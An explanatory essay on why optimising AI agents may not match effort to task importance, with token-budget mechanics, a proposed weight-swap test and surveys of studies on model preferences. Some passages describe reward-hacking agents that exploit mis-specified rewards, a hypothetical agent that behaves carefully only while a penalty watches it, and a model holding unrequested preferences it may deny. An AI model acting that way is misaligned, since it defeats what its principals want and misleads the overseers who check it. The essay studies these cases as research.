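# Value-blindness in optimising agents: why effort does not follow importance, and how priorities can be supplied

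## Tasks, effort and budgets: the background

A coding agent is a language model with tools for reading files, editing them and running commands, which let it repair or extend software with little supervision. Suppose a company gives such an agent two tickets, or entries from its list of outstanding work. The first reports that a program misspells "received" as "recieved" in its log, the running record it keeps for maintainers. The second reports that a database migration, a script meant to move customer records into a new format, loses some of them on the way. The company may lose data it cannot rebuild if the agent botches the second ticket, whereas botching the first only leaves a typo in the log.

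A benchmark, a standard set of test problems with automatic marking, usually doesn't account for that difference. The best-known benchmark for coding agents is SWE-bench, a collection of real problem reports from the code-hosting site GitHub. The agent submits a patch (a set of edits to the code), and the benchmark runs one group of tests to check that the fault is gone and another to check that whatever worked before still works. *UTBoost* (2025), a study of how rigorous those tests are, explains that a patch has to pass both groups. The SWE-bench leaderboard then reports the percentage of tasks each system solved, so a typo and a migration would each change a system's score by the same amount.

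He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, base their case on nearly the same pair, a documentation error that may briefly confuse users and a faulty migration that can corrupt live data and take weeks to fix. They sort failures into three classes by consequence, with faults in log messages in the lowest and migration errors in the highest, alongside security bypasses and irreversible deletion. The complaint is older than language models. Boehm (2006), in *Value-Based Software Engineering*, objected that much software practice and research treated every requirement, test case and defect as equally important, even though most studies of project success and failure had traced the main causes to questions of value.

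A person with both tickets would normally take more care over the migration without being asked. It is much less clear whether an artificial agent would do the same, or what, if anything, would make its effort follow importance.

### The terms, applied to the two tickets

An *optimiser* is a system that chooses among options by how well they score on an objective. The *objective* is the quantity that its makers or users built, trained or told it to maximise. For the coding agent, the objective might be the number of tickets whose tests pass. Passing two tickets then scores higher than passing one, but completing only the migration scores the same as fixing only the typo. Real language models fit this definition only roughly. A model that learned from human writing, and then from rewards for passing tests, may pursue something messier than the number of passes, and experiments are needed to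 find out how closely it behaves like an idealised optimiser.

The *principal* is the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent works, here the company. *Importance* is how much the principal gains from a task's success, or loses from its failure, compared with other tasks. It is measured by an importance weight, *w*. If the company would accept fifty uncorrected typos to avoid one broken migration, the weights are 1 and 50. Only the ratio matters, so 2 and 100 would express the same thing. He and colleagues use the weights 0, 1 and 2 for their three classes, and note that 0 is the bottom of their scale and does not imply an absence of harm.

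Importance is easy to confuse with difficulty. The migration might need only a one-line correction, while the misspelt word might be in a sentence that the program assembles from fragments in four files.

*Effort*, *e*, is whatever the agent spends on a task, in computation, time or money. The *budget* is the total effort available for a set of tasks. A convenient unit for both is the token, a word or piece of a word, since language models read and write in tokens and their providers bill by them. A ticket's *response curve* gives its chance of success as a function of the effort the agent spends on it. With invented figures, the curves for the two tickets might look like this:

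| Tokens spent on the ticket | Chance of fixing the log message | Chance of fixing the migration |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 90% | 40% |
| 100,000 | 96% | 60% |
| 150,000 | 97% | 70% |

*More compute, more capability*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), plots the same kind of curve for a whole set of tasks. It calls this a capability curve, and it shows the agent's score rising as the evaluators let it use more tokens. Real curves can be less smooth than the invented ones. In one of AISI's tests, the agent attacks a simulated computer network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. No model completed the test with fewer than 30 million tokens, so the curve stays at zero for most of its length.

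The *marginal gain* is the increase in the chance of success from one more unit of effort. If a unit is 50,000 tokens, a second unit adds 6 percentage points to the log message's chance of success and 20 to the migration's. The *opportunity cost* of putting effort into one task is what the same effort would have achieved on the best other task. So if the agent has already put one unit into each ticket and gives the next to the log message, it gains 6 points there at an opportunity cost of 20 points on the migration. Under the company's weights, that is a gain of 6 against a loss of 1,000.

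### How a language-model agent spends effort

The agent works in a loop. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, describes its own coding agent as a model that evaluates the request, calls tools, receives the results and repeats until the task is complete. *FlowPlan* (2026), a paper on reducing the token use of coding agents, adds that the model itself decides when the task is complete. Stopping is therefore one of the agent's decisions about effort. An agent makes this decision whether it submits its migration script after one successful test run or goes on to check the records one by one.

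Some of the effort goes into reasoning tokens, the text in which the model works through a problem before it acts or answers. According to OpenAI's documentation, a response may use anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of these tokens, depending on the problem. Effort also goes into tool calls, because the model has to write each call and then read the result, which may be a long file or several pages of test output. The agent sends the whole conversation back to the model at every round, so each step of a long job uses more tokens than the last. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that agentic coding uses about a thousand times as many tokens as an ordinary chat about code, and attributes most of the difference to this repeated reading.

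The agent, or whoever runs it, can also raise the chance of success by making repeated attempts. AISI distinguishes one long run, in which the agent can explore and correct its own mistakes, from several shorter independent runs, any one of which may succeed. For the migration, 150,000 tokens could be used for one long run or for three independent runs of 50,000 each. The chance of success can change with the number of tokens quite differently under the two approaches.

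Token counts don't include all the resources an agent uses. *BAGEN* (2026), a study of whether agents can keep track of their budgets, separates an agent's internal budget, the computation it uses for reasoning, from its external budget, the resources its actions use in its surroundings. A rehearsal of the migration on a full copy of the customer database might take a few dozen tokens to start and then occupy a server all night.

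The number of tokens an agent uses on a ticket depends heavily on the size of the job. AISI finds that, for software and cybersecurity tasks, work a person could finish in a minute takes an agent thousands of tokens, an hour's work takes millions, and a week's work takes billions. These figures reflect only the length of the task, so a week-long job that nobody needed would still take billions.

### Who sets the limit

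Avilla (2026) writes in *Budgets*, a guide for developers who run agents on Anthropic's platform, that an unattended agent "has no natural stopping point on cost", and gives the example of a coding loop that retries an unreliable test until morning. So people set limits from outside, which they can do in several ways.

The most common way to influence a model's effort is a setting also called effort. Both Anthropic and OpenAI let a developer set an effort level for a request, on a scale that runs up to "max". Anthropic's *Effort* page describes this level as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". According to Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* (2026), the model has learned in training how to behave at each level, and the level determines how thorough and how certain it must be before it treats the task as done. The level therefore affects how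 many files the model reads and how much it verifies, as well as how long it reasons. A separate setting, the maximum number of output tokens, imposes a hard limit and cuts the response off even if it is unfinished.

Importance can affect effort in only a few ways. According to OpenAI's documentation, its models use fewer tokens on simpler tasks and think harder about complex ones at any given effort level, but this adjustment is for complexity. The same documentation advises developers to choose the "high" setting for high-value tasks, which leaves a human to judge the value. Anthropic advises users to treat the effort level as a general preference and not to decide it task by task, so a user who follows this advice sends the typo and the migration at the same level.

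However, one phrase in Anthropic's guidance describes the default effort level as the one at which the model scales its token use to what most people would want for the task. Most people would want the model to use more tokens on customer records than on a spelling mistake, so a model that fit this description would already respond to importance to some degree, even without a priority label on the ticket. Documentation cannot show whether the model does this.

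### One allowance for each ticket, or one for both

Developers can also give some models an explicit token budget. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a feature that lets the developer set how many tokens the model may use for a whole loop and shows the model a running countdown of what remains. The limit is advisory, and the model may exceed it slightly to finish an action that would be awkward to interrupt.

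If the company puts both tickets into one request with a budget of 200,000 tokens, every token the agent uses on the log message leaves one fewer for the migration, and the countdown shows the loss. If the company instead opens two separate conversations with 100,000 tokens each, the agent in the first might correct the typo after 50,000 tokens. Whether it stops there or uses the other 50,000 on double-checking, none of them go to the migration. Within that conversation, the extra checking takes nothing away from other work. The company still loses out, because by the invented figures above, the same tokens would have raised the migration's chance of success from 60% to 70%.

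Much of the tooling around current agents takes this second form. Avilla's guide shows how to cap spending in a single session, and notes that the cap does not limit spending across an organisation or a day of traffic. In the guide's demonstration, a research agent with a $0.10 limit paused at $0.12, because the platform lets the request that exceeds the limit finish. After Avilla raised the limit to $5, the agent completed its report for $1.83. Nothing in the session indicated whether another job would have been a better use of that money.

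Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) observe in *R³-Bench* that agent benchmarks also typically budget each task separately, so a model can use its full allowance on every problem without considering the others. AISI points out that a fixed allowance per task runs out on the longest tasks first, while shorter ones still get a full attempt. If the migration is the longer of the two jobs, a cap that looks fair will cut short only the migration.

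In practice, though, tasks compete. Wang and colleagues cite a finding that more than one in ten users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, manage at least three agents at once in a given week. Those agents may each have their own conversation and limit, but they draw on finite quotas and computing capacity. Unless someone divides these resources among the agents, the division depends on which agent requests them first.

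### Value-blindness

An agent is *value-blind* if its division of effort stays the same when the importance of its tasks changes and their response curves do not. This is a descriptive label, not an established term in AI research. The term is older in moral philosophy. Bartoník's *The Concept of Value Blindness* examines the idea in the work of Dietrich von Hildebrand, where it concerns a person's failure to grasp values and partly explains why people seem to disagree in their evaluations. Here, the term describes how an agent allocates its tokens. A language model might explain very well why a migration matters more than a typo, and still divide its effort as though it didn't matter more.

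Some value-blind agents would give every ticket the same effort, but an even split is only one possible result. Suppose an agent maximises the expected number of passes and has 200,000 tokens to spend in steps of 50,000, with the response curves in the table. An even split yields 1.56 expected passes, while giving 50,000 tokens to the log message and 150,000 to the migration yields 1.60. To an onlooker, the agent's choice of the second split would look like sensible concern for customer data.

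Exchanging the two columns makes the migration the easy job and the misspelt word the hard one. The same agent then spends 150,000 tokens on the spelling and 50,000 on the migration, for the same 1.60 passes. This leaves the migration with a 10% chance of failure, which another 50,000 tokens would have cut to 4%.

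## What it means for an agent to have a notion of importance

The pass-maximising agent moved its tokens when the two tickets' response curves were swapped. The reverse experiment is more revealing. It keeps the curves fixed and swaps the tickets' value to the company, to see whether the agent moves any tokens. An agent could fail this test for more than one reason, because "a notion of importance" can mean three different things.

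### Representing importance, using it, and having the right weights

An agent *represents* importance if it can say which task matters more, or if something inside it tracks the difference. It *uses* importance if it puts more effort into the tasks it represents as more important. It has the *right weights* if the importance it gives each task matches the importance its principal gives it.

Language models are fairly good at representing importance. He and colleagues gave a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, little more than the text of each task's problem report and asked it to assign the task to one of three consequence classes. Of the 44 tasks labelled as highest class, it put 39 in that class and five in the middle one. The labels came from the same model after it had seen the correct patch, so these results partly reflect the model's consistency with itself.

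*Can You Trust an LLM with Your Life-Changing Decision?* (2025) reports a direction in a model's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output, that corresponds to high stakes. Pushing the activations along this direction made answers to low-stakes questions, such as whether to buy a laptop, more cautious. Pushing them the other way made answers about weightier decisions more directive. The representation therefore affects at least the tone of the model's answers, but these results don't settle whether it also affects how much effort the model makes.

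He and colleagues found that the reasoning models they examined matched their effort to how consequential a task was weakly at best. One of those models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, also labelled tasks, and it never put one from the highest class in the lowest.

Importance can also guide an agent's effort when the weights it assigns are wrong. Suppose the agent gives most of its budget to the migration because customer records sound serious. Unknown to the agent, the migration runs on a disposable copy of the database, and the alarm that wakes the company's engineers at night works by searching the log for the word "received". The wording of the log therefore matters more than the migration, although the agent ranked it lower.

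The right ranking depends on whose software it is. He et al. had two models score the severity of 100 tasks under several declared contexts. When the context changed from a hobby project to a safety-critical industrial control system, only 36% of the tasks in the most severe quarter stayed there for one model, and 52% for the other. The models' scores also differed under the same instructions. Qwen put 14.7% of the tasks in the highest class, and DeepSeek put 54.7% there.

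### The weight-swap test

Let *e*(*w*₁, *w*₂) be an agent's division of a fixed budget between two tasks with weights *w*₁ and *w*₂. The agent is value-blind between them if *e*(*w*₁, *w*₂) = *e*(*w*₂, *w*₁) for all weights when the response curves are held fixed. To test this, the company would run the agent twice on the same two tickets, with the same code, tests and budget. In the first run, it would tell the agent that the records are the only copy and that only a maintainer reads the log. In the second, it would tell the agent that the records are a disposable copy and that an alarm depends on the log.

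With the invented response curves from the first section and a budget of 200,000 tokens, the possible splits score as follows. Each weighted score is the sum of the two chances of success, each multiplied by its weight.

| Tokens for log message / migration | Expected passes | Weighted score, log 1 and migration 50 | Weighted score, log 50 and migration 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 / 150,000 | 1.60 | 35.9 | 45.7 |
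| 100,000 / 100,000 | 1.56 | 31.0 | 48.6 |
| 150,000 / 50,000 | 1.37 | 21.0 | 48.9 |

An agent that maximises passes chooses the first split both before and after the weights are swapped. An agent that maximises the weighted score chooses the first split under the original weights and the last one after the swap. Their behaviour therefore distinguishes them only after the swap.

Swapping two weights that are close together may not change the best division of tokens. With weights of 3 and 2, the first split has the highest weighted score whichever ticket gets the 3, so even an agent that understood importance perfectly would not move its tokens. The test needs weights far enough apart that swapping them changes the best division.

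Psychologists have applied the same logic to animals for decades. The review *Investigating habits* describes an early experiment in which animals learned to press a lever for a reward. The experimenter then paired the reward with a drug that causes nausea. When the animals returned to the lever, with no reward available, those with moderate training pressed less. Their pressing had therefore depended on what the reward was worth to them, since the change should not have affected a reflex.

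*The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals*, another review, pairs this "devaluation" test with a second one, in which the reward starts to arrive whether or not the animal presses the lever. The second test changes what the action achieves. For the coding agent, the equivalent would be changing a response curve. The pass-maximising agent would respond to that change but ignore a devaluation. A mouse that behaved this way would stop pressing the lever once pressing no longer affected the reward, but would keep pressing it for food that made it sick.

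A devaluation test can mislead if the outcome has not really lost its value. In some experiments, people ate one food until they were full and then went on earning more of it, which seemed to show that habits form after a single day of training. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that the food had kept its value because participants might have wanted it for later. They replaced the food with money, so that the devalued outcome now meant a loss, and far fewer of their 107 participants behaved as if by habit. Participants who misunderstood the instructions about the new values were more likely to behave this way. The equivalent check for an AI agent is to ask it after the swap which ticket matters more. If it gives the old answer, it has failed to represent the new weights, and the test cannot show whether it would use them.

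Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, ran something close to a swap test on seven language models. They first had each model choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another, and fitted a ranking to the choices. The rankings were coherent and predicted held-out choices with an average accuracy of 94%. Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. The prompts came in pairs that differed only in whether a sponsor would fund an outcome near the top or near the bottom of that model's ranking if the piece won.

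Judges who could not see the prompts preferred the piece written for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The tasks left room for better work, since pieces written when the model was directly urged to perform well won 76.8% of comparisons. The model clearly had a ranking but did not use it. Unlike in the example of the two tickets, the ranking was the model's own rather than a principal's, the judges measured quality rather than effort, and no two tasks competed for one budget.

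### Which system the test is about

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar kind of intervention to define an agent as a system that would adapt how it acts if its actions influenced the world differently. A rock that happens to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider. A thermostat isn't one either, because it would carry on as before if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent.

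The result of the swap test also depends on which system is being tested. A trained model may ignore a change of weights in its instructions, while the company's engineers, when told of the change, retrain the model or give the migration a larger allowance. In that case the model is value-blind, but the larger system of model and engineers is not. The tester also has to tell the system about the new weights. A careful human contractor who is never told that the database is a disposable copy will keep guarding it, but this doesn't show that the contractor is blind to importance.

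### Degrees of sensitivity

In the table, an agent that weighs the tickets perfectly moves 100,000 tokens after the swap. An agent that moves 20,000 makes a fifth of that shift. This fraction, the agent's shift divided by that of an ideal agent with the same response curves, is a simple measure of how far the agent uses importance. An agent might also respond strongly to some kinds of stakes and hardly at all to others. For example, Zhou and Ackerman's models did no better work for outcomes they preferred, but they did worse work when winning would fund something plainly harmful.

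A related measure already exists for a single task. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as how far a model uses the capabilities it has towards a given goal:

goal-directedness = (actual score − score of random actions) / (score with full use of capabilities − score of random actions)

In one test, models had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using noisy measurements that they could repeat as often as they liked. The researchers first measured how accurately each model estimated the height of one block when that was its only job. They then simulated the towers it would build with that accuracy and compared them with the towers it did build. Most of the models, which dated from early 2025 or before, built shorter towers than the simulations predicted, often because they took too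 few measurements. Prompts meant to motivate them helped only somewhat.

The denominator separates a model's ability from its effort. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that consistent failure may reflect limited ability rather than the absence of a goal. The swap test holds the response curves fixed for the same reason. But an agent could score a perfect 1 on each task separately and still be value-blind when two tasks compete.

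### Why a correlation is weaker evidence

A correlation between a task's importance and the effort an agent puts into it can have other causes, so labelling a few hundred tasks by importance and looking for that correlation is an easier test but a less reliable one. Important tickets might come with longer descriptions or touch more files. The pass-maximising agent gave the migration three times as many tokens as the typo purely because of the response curves. The correlation can also be missing in an agent that does have a notion of importance, if the important tasks in the sample happen to need little effort.

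The same doubt applies to difficulty. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) notes that longer reasoning on harder problems could be a pattern learned in training, where harder problems come with longer worked examples. The study therefore varied difficulty experimentally, using a task with no correct answer and inputs of similar length.

In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) asked five models to rate, from 0 to 100, how motivated they were to do various tasks. The ratings correlated with judged performance at about 0.33 to 0.41, but raising them did not reliably improve performance. Promising a model $1,000 for success raised its ratings, as did several other encouragements, but the effects on performance varied from model to model. Only discouragement had a reliable effect. Models told that the task was meaningless gave shorter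 and worse answers.

### Difficulty, uncertainty, urgency and reward

Importance is distinct from other properties that are easily mistaken for it, such as difficulty. He and colleagues found that the two were nearly unrelated across 300 coding tasks. They measured difficulty by how often 16 systems failed each task, and its rank correlation with consequence lay between −0.11 and +0.05, depending on who or what assigned the consequence labels.

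*Uncertainty* concerns what the agent knows. A trial run may make the agent much surer that its migration script works, but it doesn't change how much the customer records are worth. Uncertainty does affect the marginal gain, because it changes how much another check is likely to help.

*Urgency* is about how soon a task must be done. If a typo in the log message must be fixed for a release at noon and the migration is due next week, the agent should fix the typo first but still save most of its effort for the migration. People confuse urgency with importance. Zhu et al. (2018) studied choices between urgent and important tasks in *The Mere Urgency Effect*, and an account of the effect in Medical Xpress (2018) reports that people may choose an unimportant chore over an essential one simply because they feel they must beat a deadline. People also make the opposite mistake. In an experiment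 described in *Navigating the Balance Between Urgency and Importance*, participants who did not plan the order of their tasks gave importance too much priority and earned fewer points as a result.

The size of an effect is also an unreliable guide to importance. Kahane's *Importance, Value, and Causal Impact* distinguishes the view that something's importance is the difference it makes to value from the rival view that importance requires enough causal impact. The weights here follow the first view. A script that rewrites ten million temporary files has a large effect on the disk, but it has little importance if the system rebuilds those files overnight.

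*Reward* is the number a training process gives an agent for what it does. Designers can make the reward reflect importance, for example by giving 50 points for a sound migration and 1 for a corrected typo, but they often give one point for each passing ticket instead.

In reinforcement learning, the training of agents by reward, the *value function* gives the reward an agent can expect from a given state onward. A half-finished ticket may have earned nothing yet and still have a high value, because a pass is close. This value can be confused with importance, but it is computed from the reward and contains no separate information about what matters to the principal. If each pass earns one point, an almost finished typo fix and an almost finished migration have the same value.

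### Ends and means

The distinction between reward and value also helps when people want some things for their own sake and others only for what they lead to. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of an AI assistant that sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. In the second case, the assistant would do better to find her a healthier ice cream.

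A reward function learned from such choices tends to mix ends with means. In their notation, *r* is the true reward, which covers only ends, and *V* is the value function, which also credits the means. A learned reward *r̂* conflates the two if, after rescaling, it equals (1 − *β*)*r* + *βV* for some *β* above 0. They show that even a small *β* can do a lot of damage.

The model has three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state, where the reward is 0. From there it can move to a stepping stone, where the reward is −1, and then to a goal, where the reward is large. It then returns to the common state for a long wait. If the goal's reward is 1,000 and the wait averages 100 steps, an agent that keeps repeating this circuit receives an average reward of about 10 per step.

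Now suppose the learned reward wrongly credits the stepping stone with 50. The agent can collect 50 on every step by staying there, so it never reaches the goal, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of conflation leads to this result once the goal is valuable enough and the wait is long enough. They point to an agent trained on the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* that climbed to the top of a ladder on the way to a key and stayed there.

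A good list of importance weights would attach them to ends and let the agent work out what the means are worth, because much of an agent's work consists of means. If a company wants a backup before a migration and then cancels the migration, the backup loses most of its importance. An observer who saw only the request for the backup might wrongly conclude that the company values backups highly. One can test whether an agent derives the value of means from ends by lowering the weight of an end and checking whether effort on the means falls too.

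### Weights that stay with the evaluator

Sometimes correct weights exist, but the agent never receives them. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) proposes measuring a system's intelligence by how efficiently it acquires skills over a range of tasks. To combine results from different tasks, he introduces a task-value function, which assigns a number to each level of skill at each task. The value never falls as skill rises, and it can be zero for a task nobody cares about. Chollet calls this function the "subjective frame of reference" of his definition. Someone measuring human-like intelligence would assign high values to tasks relevant to human life.

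Only the evaluator uses these values, when adding up the results. The system being measured learns from feedback on each task, and Chollet assumes it tries to do well without modelling why it should. A coding benchmark could likewise count the migration fifty times as heavily as the typo, which would make the published ranking of agents more informative. But the agents would divide their effort as before unless somebody also used those weights to train or instruct them.

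### Hard cases

In *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, a 2011 essay, the blogger Scott Alexander imagines a robot that scans its surroundings with a camera and fires a laser at anything blue. An observer would say that it wants to rid the world of blue objects, but when a projector casts a blue hologram in front of it, the robot shoots repeatedly at the hologram and ignores the projector. Adding a module with human-level intelligence that understands holograms doesn't change this behavior, because the firing code doesn't use the module's output. Alexander concludes that the robot is "a behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer", and that any goal belonged to its builders.

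The robot is value-blind: if a blue bomb and a blue letterbox swapped places, it would fire the same shots. It is also not an optimiser, because it doesn't adjust when its shots achieve nothing. Value-blindness therefore doesn't show that a system is pursuing an objective single-mindedly. Firing at the hologram doesn't prove that a robot isn't an optimiser, either. In the comments on the essay, Wei Dai describes a robot that behaves the same way but does choose its actions by their consequences. It represents the world as a flat grid of coloured cells that change colour when shot, so it would fire at the hologram too.

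A chess engine has the opposite profile. It can prefer one strong move to another by a hundredth of a pawn, but it has no information about whether the game matters. Given the same position and the same time on the clock, it will search the same way in a world championship as in a casual game, so it is value-blind between games. Within a game, an engine may search longer at a critical moment. If the tasks are the individual moves and the aim is to win, its effort then follows importance. An agent is therefore value-blind only relative to a particular set of tasks. Chollet's scheme treats chess as one task and each position as a situation within it, and at that level the engine's evaluations of positions don't measure how much chess is worth.

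An agent that maximises the number of closed tickets doesn't change how it spends its tokens when told that the records are irreplaceable. But suppose the company suspends the agent for a month after any serious loss of data. Because it can't close tickets while suspended, it now takes great care over the migration, and after a swap it would take the same care over the log. It passes the test because protecting important data has become a means to closing tickets. On its last day of service, when suspension would no longer reduce the number of tickets it closes, it would stop taking this care. The company can't detect this from a single successful swap and would have to repeat the test with the penalty removed.

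The last case is an assistant that labels the severity of every ticket correctly and then puts the same effort into each one. It represents importance and has the right weights, but it is still value-blind. It is the easiest of the value-blind agents here to fix, because someone else can read its labels and decide how much effort each ticket gets.

Even so, an agent's effort can be equal by one measure and unequal by another. On a sample of 80 coding tasks, He and colleagues raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's allowance of reasoning tokens from 1,024 to 16,000 and saw no consistent improvement. On another sample, giving it eight attempts at a task instead of one raised its success rate from 14% to 37%. An assistant that reasoned for equally long about both tickets, but made eight attempts at the migration and one at the typo, would be using importance to allocate attempts, the resource that raised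 success in these tests. It would be value-blind only if it still made eight attempts at the migration and one at the typo after the two tickets swapped importance.

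## The argument that an optimiser has no ranking of its tasks beyond its objective

An assistant that labels both tickets correctly and then treats them alike may look like a slip by its designers. But there is a short argument that one should expect nothing else from an optimiser whose objective counts tickets:

1. An optimiser ranks outcomes only by its objective.
2. The objectives that developers use to train and score present agents mostly count tasks alike. An average accuracy does this, and so does a reward of one point for each task passed.
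3. Nothing else in the system supplies weights, because effort costs the agent nothing and each task runs alone.

Therefore, the agent's effort will not follow importance.

The conclusion is hard to avoid if "objective" means the same thing throughout. But premise 1 is most plausible on one reading of the word and premise 2 on another, and this difference causes most of the argument's problems. Premise 3 has a separate problem, since it assumes that an agent can learn what a task is worth from what it gives up by making an effort.

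### Why more intelligence does not supply a ranking

Premise 1 has its roots in David Hume's argument, in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), that reason alone never moves anyone to act. A person can use reason to discover that a script will delete customer records, and how to prevent it, but if they are indifferent to the records, they have no motive to prevent it. Hume called reason "the slave of the passions", and by "passions" he meant desires and aversions of every kind.

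Hume did allow that a preference can be unreasonable if it rests on a false belief, or if the chosen means will not achieve the end. So reason can correct an agent that neglects the migration because it wrongly believes the database is a disposable copy. But an agent that knows the records are the only copy, and whose objective gives one point per ticket, has made neither mistake.

Nick Bostrom applied a similar idea to machines in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His orthogonality thesis says that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, so the thesis doesn't require Hume to be right about reason in some richer sense. A more capable agent would find more of the faults in the migration script if it looked for them, but the extra capability wouldn't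 by itself give it a motive to look harder.

The thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not which ones training on human writing tends to produce, so it can't establish that a language model is indifferent to customer records.

The modern version of premise 1 uses utility functions, and *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin et al., 2025) gives the standard construction. An agent's preferences are complete if, for any two outcomes, it prefers one or is indifferent between them. They are transitive if an agent that prefers *x* to *y* and *y* to *z* also prefers *x* to *z*. When both conditions hold, one can assign every outcome a number *U* such that *U*(*x*) is greater than *U*(*y*) exactly when the agent prefers *x* to *y*.

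These numbers describe the agent's preferences and don't cause them, so nobody needs to have written *U* into the agent. On this reading, premise 1 can hardly be false, because if an agent consistently cared more about the migration, its utility function would reflect that preference.

Premise 2, though, is about the score that developers chose, and a trained agent may not rank outcomes by that score. Training by reward strengthens whatever behaviour happened to score well, and the resulting dispositions may favour things that the reward never measured.

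There is evidence that language models prefer some tasks to others. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) had 20 models choose between two tasks and then start on the one they chose. Their preferences were strong and largely shared. When choosing questions to answer, nearly all the models most preferred those that called for the kind of thing they write when left to write freely. The most and least popular categories were typically over 600 Elo points apart, which corresponds to choosing the favourite about 97% of the time. On work tasks, the models tended to prefer professional and technical jobs to real estate.

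Wang, Lobanova and colleagues argue that training objectives don't easily explain many of these tastes. If they are right, current language models rank tasks by more than their training reward, and premise 1 is false of them in the sense that the argument needs. That doesn't make the models sensitive to importance, because a taste such as a dislike of real estate doesn't direct a model's effort towards a company's fragile database.

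### Priorities that a planner works out for itself

One objection to premise 1 is that any competent planner ranks its own subtasks. Suppose the company asks an agent for a working release by Friday. If the migration succeeds, the release works with a probability of 95%, and if it fails, 5%. Correcting the log message raises the probability from 94% to 95%. The agent can then calculate an importance for each subtask:

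derived importance = P(goal achieved if the subtask succeeds) − P(goal achieved if it fails)

This comes to 0.90 for the migration and 0.01 for the log message, a ratio of 90 to 1, although nobody gave the agent any weights.

Language models seem to have preferences of roughly this kind. Mazeika and colleagues constructed 20 scenarios, each with two starting situations and two possible endings. One starting situation might lead to the good ending 70% of the time, and the other 20%. The researchers checked how well a single assignment of reward to the endings fitted a model's preferences among all four states. The fit improved as models became more capable. It disappeared when the researchers replaced the realistic probabilities with unrealistic ones, which suggests that the models' preferences depended on how likely each starting situation was to lead to each ending.

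The usual reply is that such a planner ranks means but not goals. If the company wants both a working release and a readable log, the planner can work out what each goal requires, but not how much of one to give up for the other. If the objective is one point per closed ticket, each ticket is itself a goal, with a derived importance of 1.

That reply is correct, but the same planner would rank the same two tickets very differently if the company had asked it to keep its customers, because both tickets would then be means to that goal. Whether an agent faces a flat list therefore depends partly on how close its stated goal is to what the company ultimately wants. Such a goal is also difficult to use, because the agent needs accurate beliefs about what keeps customers, and few companies want only one thing.

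### What a flat count leaves out

A flat count of passes omits the importance weights, but it still favours common tasks. If a training set contains 1,000 typo fixes and 10 migrations, raising the pass rate on typo fixes by one percentage point adds 10 expected passes, while raising it on migrations by 50 points adds only 5. The tasks whose failure would be worst for a company may well be rare.

Premise 2 fairly describes many scores and rewards. The serious objection is that it describes only part of what shapes a language model. Before receiving any reward for passing tests, the model learned to predict human writing, in which people treat lost data as a disaster and a misspelt log message as a nuisance. Developers then usually train it further on people's judgements of which answers are better. The model could learn human views about importance at either stage, without anyone assigning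 explicit weights.

*Utility Engineering* is the best-known attempt to measure the preferences that models have absorbed. Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as the model receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They showed these in pairs to 23 models, 18 of them open-source, and asked which state the model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked about each pair in both orders, so that a model that tended to answer "A" regardless of content would be scored as indifferent.

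To turn the answers into utilities, they assumed that the utility of each outcome varies a little from one occasion to the next, with a mean *μ* and a variance *σ*². The probability that a model prefers *x* to *y* is then:

P(*x* preferred to *y*) = Φ( (*μ*ₓ − *μ*ᵧ) / √(*σ*ₓ² + *σ*ᵧ²) )

Here Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. If the two means differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84% of the time. A good fit across many pairs means that a single set of utilities can account for the model's choices.

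The fit improved steadily with model size. Cycles, in which a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*, fell below 1% of sampled triples in the largest models. Choosing by coin toss would produce cycles in a quarter of triples. The researchers could also predict a larger model's utilities fairly accurately from its internal activations. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named their own highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

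These results make it difficult to maintain that a language model's only ranking is the one in its reward, but they also give little reason to trust the other ranking they reveal. The researchers estimate that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan, a preference that no principal requested and that the model may deny when asked directly.

### Criticisms of the measured preferences

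Forcing a model to answer "A" or "B" may make it seem to have a preference when it has none. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, asked 24 models to compare abstract values such as truthfulness and privacy, but also let them answer that the two were equal or that it depends. Depending on the model, 48% to 100% of the answers were neutral. Much of the apparent ranking under forced choice could therefore reflect indifference or uncertainty.

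But "it depends" is a sensible answer when someone asks whether truthfulness matters more than privacy. It would even be sensible for the two tickets if nobody had explained what the database was for. The preferences that remained were still meaningful. For one large model, Llama 3.1 405B, the rank correlation between its stated values and its choices in concrete dilemmas rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7 once it could give neutral answers about the abstract values. When the models could also give neutral answers in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them, because few decisive choices were left to compare.

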